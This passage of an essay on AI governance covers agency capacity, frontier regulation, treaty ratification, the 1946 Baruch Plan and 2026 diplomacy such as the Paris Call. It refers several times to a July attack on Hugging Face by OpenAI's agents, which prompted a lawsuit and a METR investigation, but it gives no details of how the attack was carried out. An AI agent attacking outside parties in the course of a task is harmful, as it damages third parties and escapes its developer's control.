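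If the suit survives OpenAI's first objections, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including on subjects outside the METR investigation. A judge could also order safeguards that no agency can now require. But the state sued four months after the attack, the case may take years, and the judge will have no technical staff. The two sides could also settle and keep much of the evidence private. The lawsuit lets California respond to one incident, but it can't replace regular inspection.

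### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy, radical optionality, is to build the missing capacity now and put off most rules. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
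4. Building the capacity to govern it will take years.

If all four are right, governments will start too late if they wait for certainty, but any detailed rules they write today will probably be the wrong ones. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

Their program is mostly about information and people. Developers would report sensitive findings to the government and publish the rest, and auditors would later check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Employees who warn an agency about a serious danger would have legal protection even if no law had been broken. California's SB 53, by comparison, mostly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risks. Congress would put CAISSI into law with more money and a wider remit. Governments would pay more for technical staff and could keep a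 "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. They would also help companies protect their models from theft, since a government can't control how a model is used once a foreign spy has copied it.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money on a measure, because a 5 percent chance of helping such a huge transition go well would repay the cost many times over. Taken literally, this argument could justify almost any program. But the sums are small. Raising CAISI's present funding to Obernolte's $100 million would take another $85 million, less than half of what a three-month delay costs the owner of a single 100-megawatt data center.

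A more serious worry is that if the government builds capacity without rules, the authority to act will come too late. An agency could discover that a model is dangerous and still need Congress to authorize stopping it, which would mean getting past all the veto points that have held up an AI law since 2023. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their program because they fear abuse. They do support rules that Congress would pass now but that would take effect only after a specific event, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill. Such rules seem to be the best answer to the objection, because legislators who doubt the danger can more easily agree to a rule they think will never apply. Legislators would still have to agree on the trigger and on who decides when a model has reached it.

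Companies may also support the strategy out of self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger role for the American center, and testing by a friendly agency constrains developers less than a binding limit would. A developer could praise capacity building for years while opposing every rule that would use that capacity. This suggests judging companies' support by whether they accept compulsory audits and triggers fixed in advance, which could hurt their interests. The policies can still be worthwhile, since regulators would need the same staff and information under stricter laws.

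### Can regulation reach the frontier?

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary of energy, doubts that governments can restrain frontier development. He accepts that they can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but thinks development is harder to control for three reasons. Inspectors can't verify compliance, because a data center training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Countries won't hold back when AI brings military and economic power. And restraint would be unpopular, because it would prevent benefits such as better medicine and higher productivity as well as dangers.

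He also questions the popular comparison with bank supervision, in which examiners work with a bank continuously and in confidence. Banks tolerate examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use.

Koonin is too pessimistic about the largest training runs. His example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on rented computers, well short of the frontier. The largest data centers use as much power as a city and show up in satellite images. Inspectors can use these images to decide where to go, though the images don't show what the chips are doing. A company that depends on such sites can't quickly move abroad, since most of that computing capacity is in the United States.

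Koonin's argument is stronger for later years, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. At the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in four years. Far more organizations could then train it, and supervisors would struggle to find them all. Controls on the largest training runs therefore provide a delay of a few years, which is valuable if people use it to prepare defenses, one of Koonin's main recommendations.

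Koonin's other domestic proposals are close to Winter and Bullock's. He would make American developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents, and open those records to a government body. That body could require a company to reduce a risk, but companies would not need its approval to release a model. He also wants public money for research into how AI models work internally, so that inspectors can rely less on how models behave in tests. They disagree mainly about strict rules. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to impose them, while Koonin expects strict limits on development to fail and fears they would give the lead to less accountable countries.

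### When the supervisor is the danger

A government that can inspect every AI company can misuse what it finds. Officials with access to a company's systems could use it to read what customers type into them. Officials who can order a developer to make a model safer might also order it to make the model more obedient to them. Mann's point that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends applies especially to AI, because AI could let a few officials read and act on far more information than any human staff could handle.

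In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A state that is too weak can't protect people from private power, and one that outgrows the courts, press and associations that check it becomes despotic. To stay in the corridor between these outcomes, state and society both have to keep gaining strength. Nobody can measure how wide the corridor is, so the theory can't be used to work out how many inspectors are too many. It does imply that a country that expands its supervision of AI should strengthen the bodies that watch the supervisors at the same time.

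In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

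Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be abusing its powers. They also point out that it might need the same powers in a real emergency, such as cutting a company off from defense contracts or forcing it to change a model. Judges who can block abuses can also block justified orders. One way to reduce this conflict would be to let an urgent order take effect immediately but expire within weeks unless the government shows its evidence to a court and the court approves the order.

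Powerful agencies can also hide their failures. An agency that has approved a dangerous model has a motive to conceal its mistake, like the Chinese officials who concealed bad news from their superiors. CAISSI has stopped publishing and its staff report to the White House, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its tests are good or whether politics affects the results. Some findings have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but an agency can publish its methods, disclose that it tested a model, and show the rest to congressional committees or independent auditors.

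### AI for officials and objectors

AI also changes how much officials and their opponents can do. The Hugging Face investigators would have needed far more than six days without AI. For environmental reviews, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built tools that search past federal studies and sort public comments. Idaho National Laboratory has worked with Microsoft on software that drafts the long safety reports needed to license nuclear plants. The British government's Extract tool turns old planning maps and documents into usable data within minutes, a job that takes a planner an hour or two.

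These tools should help most where skilled people spend their time on paperwork, as with American environmental impact statements. They could also make the paperwork worse, since an agency that fears lawsuits can now add another thousand pages with almost no effort. Given the correlated errors that Li and Hai found, checking the result with the same model would add little protection, so the check has to come from a human expert or a different kind of test.

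Objectors have similar tools. A British service called Objector charges £45 to examine a planning application and draft objections to it. Such services could make the system fairer by giving people who can't afford a lawyer some of the advantage that rich neighborhoods already have. They could also overwhelm a planning office. At ten minutes a letter, an official would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to read 10,000 letters. Mass commenting predates chatbots; New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake.

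Software can easily group identical letters, but a language model can word each letter differently and give each a slightly different legal argument. Officials can't safely ignore these letters, because a court may fault an agency that overlooked a serious point. The American permitting law of December 2026 may add to the problem because it lets only commenters sue. Anyone who might want to sue later has good reason to comment now, and AI makes that nearly free. Agencies could respond by verifying that commenters are real and answering each distinct argument once, however many people send it.

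## International agreement and national vetoes

A government that supervises its own AI developers well still can't inspect a laboratory in another country unless that country agrees. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, which makes it the extreme case of serial approval. Negotiators have to agree on a text, each government has to get it accepted at home, and most treaties let members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

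The 1996 ban on nuclear tests shows how demanding this can be. It takes effect only once 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. If each had a 98 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would is

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 41%

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and their decisions have not been independent. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified. Nine of the 44 ratifications are now missing, and several of the holdouts have little reason to ratify before the others do.

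### Two thirds of the Senate

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, compared with 41 for an ordinary bill. The Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the country into the League of Nations, failed in March 1920 even though senators voted 49 to 35 in favor. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lost 48 to 51 in 1999.

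The political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining in 1988 as a "two-level game". Leaders negotiate abroad and at home at the same time, and a deal has to be one that both countries could ratify. A hard-to-please US Senate makes it less likely that such a deal exists. When one does exist, the Senate's resistance helps American negotiators, because they can truthfully tell the other side that it won't accept anything weaker.

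Domestic vetoes should also make a country's promises to other governments more believable, as they do its promises to investors. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that other governments have better reason to trust agreements that a legislature helped to make. The American rule provides only part of this benefit, because the Constitution doesn't say who can take the country out of a treaty, and in practice presidents do it alone. George W. Bush left a treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, and Donald Trump left one banning medium-range missiles in 2019. Neither asked the Senate, although both treaties had required its approval by a two-thirds vote. The Senate's veto therefore gives foreign governments little protection once a treaty is in force, even though it makes the treaty harder to conclude.

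Congress can limit a president's power to withdraw from a treaty. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either two-thirds approval in the Senate or a new law. No court has tested the restriction, but senators could attach a similar one to an agreement on AI.

US presidents can also avoid the Senate by making agreements on their own authority, which are easier to reach and to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

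### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic technology under international control. Many of the scientists who had built the bombs expected other countries to catch up within a few years. That January the United Nations had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control.

The American design came from a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer strongly influenced their work. The same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs, so if countries ran the plants themselves, inspectors would forever have to work out what each country intended to do with the material. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do only safe work, such as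 using radioactive materials in medicine. If inspectors found anyone else enriching uranium, that would be a violation, whatever the excuse. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain much of a lead.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because Baruch's standing in Congress would help get a treaty through the Senate. Baruch thought the consultants had neglected enforcement. In his speech to the commission on June 14, 1946, he called for guaranteed punishment of offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such punishment, so he added, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The plan would take effect in stages, and the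 United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, with arrangements for control to follow. The Soviet government had several objections to Baruch's plan:

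- Most members of the United Nations usually voted with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishing it.
- An authority that ran mines and power plants would put part of the Soviet economy under foreign management.
- Inspectors would see military and industrial sites in a country that kept them secret.
- The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more.

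None of these was unreasonable. The Americans had an equally good reason to refuse Gromyko's offer, which would have required them to destroy their bombs with no way to check whether anyone else was building them.

On December 30 the commission endorsed the main American proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up a veto that it could use to refuse. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of declared plants but still rejected international ownership. The commission reported a deadlock in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

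Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the consultants, blamed Baruch's additions. He thought that talk of punishment added nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. He also thought such talk would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, puts more weight on Stalin, who had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945 and saw an American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power.

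Holloway's explanation seems the strongest. The Soviet Union also rejected foreign ownership and wide-ranging inspection, which were in the plan before Baruch changed it, so dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved it. In Tsebelis's terms, Stalin's default solution was a Soviet bomb within a few years, and he preferred that to anything the Americans could offer. Truman's default was a monopoly that his advisers expected to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but they took four.

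In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons for other technologies from the Baruch Plan of 1946. They found that a radical scheme can win broad support when a technology threatens people's survival, but that the support can be shallow or cynical. For example, a government may back a plan because it expects a rival to refuse and take the blame. Secrecy probably did harm, because Soviet spies had already passed on much of the bomb's design, while American voters and most officials had to debate the plan without knowing how many bombs their own country had. Scientists shaped the proposals but needed political skill to get them adopted. Public opinion favored cooperation at times but was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking in these years as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy.

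One failure can't show which changes would have produced success, but the consultants' design is still useful. Koonin doubts that inspectors could tell dangerous uses of a data center from harmless ones. The consultants faced the same problem with uranium and proposed to solve it by allowing only the authority to carry out the ambiguous activity. The equivalent for AI would be an international body that ran all the largest data centers. Companies and governments would have to hand over far more than the uranium industry of 1946, and the United States would give up the most because it has most of the world's AI computing power.

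### Consensus or a club

Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under a convention on inhumane weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a decision. In 2019 the members agreed on eleven guiding principles. In 2021 many countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, doubted the need for one. The talks continued, but formal negotiations had not begun by the end of 2025. The General Assembly can pass resolutions on these weapons by majority, but they are not binding. It passed one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

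Members of the same convention had failed in 1996 to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty outside it. They finished in about a year, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban still helped, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its people whether or not Russia does the same. The ban was less secure where members felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they were leaving.

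A club of countries that limited their own AI development would have a harder time, since outsiders could take the lead. It would need to include the leading developers or control something they need. Export controls on chips come closest to this. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined American restrictions on the machines that make advanced chips, so three governments could constrain China without its consent. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes a newer group that aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Officials from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates, signed the declaration. The Netherlands, where one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, is not among those countries.

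### Four diplomatic steps in 2026

The United States and China started official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

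After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They published almost the same text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese version kept "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

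A communication channel between two governments can be useful even without inspections, because both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government can share only what it knows, and no federal AI agency could have compelled OpenAI to explain its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Neither side has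 explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

The Paris Call of November 9 is much more detailed. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and six governments signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Those absences matter a great deal, since Google alone holds a large share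 of the world's AI computing power.

The signatories promised to develop common methods for testing frontier models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover a case like the July attack. The agreement is weak on outside testing, which developers will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but the American government has set no compulsory ones. The Dutch copy lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), omits the word, and neither copy gives anyone a right to inspect.

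On November 23 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had set a similar deadline in 2023, when he asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

| | Whose consent it needs | Capacity to verify |
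|---|---|---|
| **September dialogue and incident channel** | The American and Chinese governments | None, since each side decides what to report |
| **November understanding on military AI** | The two presidents | None |
| **Paris Call** | Each government or company that signs | Some, if signatories build the shared tests, but no right of access |
| **Guterres's framework** | UN member states, which have yet to negotiate it | None yet, though he wants independent oversight |

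None of the three agreements went to the US Senate, which helps explain why governments reached them so quickly. It also means a later president could drop the two with China as easily as the Geneva talks ended. Guterres's framework could be another declaration, but if it gave inspectors legal rights inside American companies, it would probably need a treaty or a law from Congress.

### Verifying without full consent

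Countries have sometimes made verification easier by limiting what they promise. In the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1963 the two countries and Britain left underground tests out of their treaty and banned all others, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

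Governments can also build verification systems before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, but its signatories have paid for a network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Only on-site inspections have to wait until the remaining required countries ratify the treaty.

Satellite images already let outsiders estimate the size and power supply of a data center such as Huawei's at Horinger. A limit on the total size of AI data centers would therefore be much easier to check than a promise about what companies train in them or how armies use the results. But it would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and better training methods would weaken it every year. To check anything more precise, inspectors would need access to the chips or to the companies' records.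 Britain, Japan and the other signatories of the Paris Call could develop and test methods for such inspections among themselves, without waiting for the United States or China to let inspectors in.
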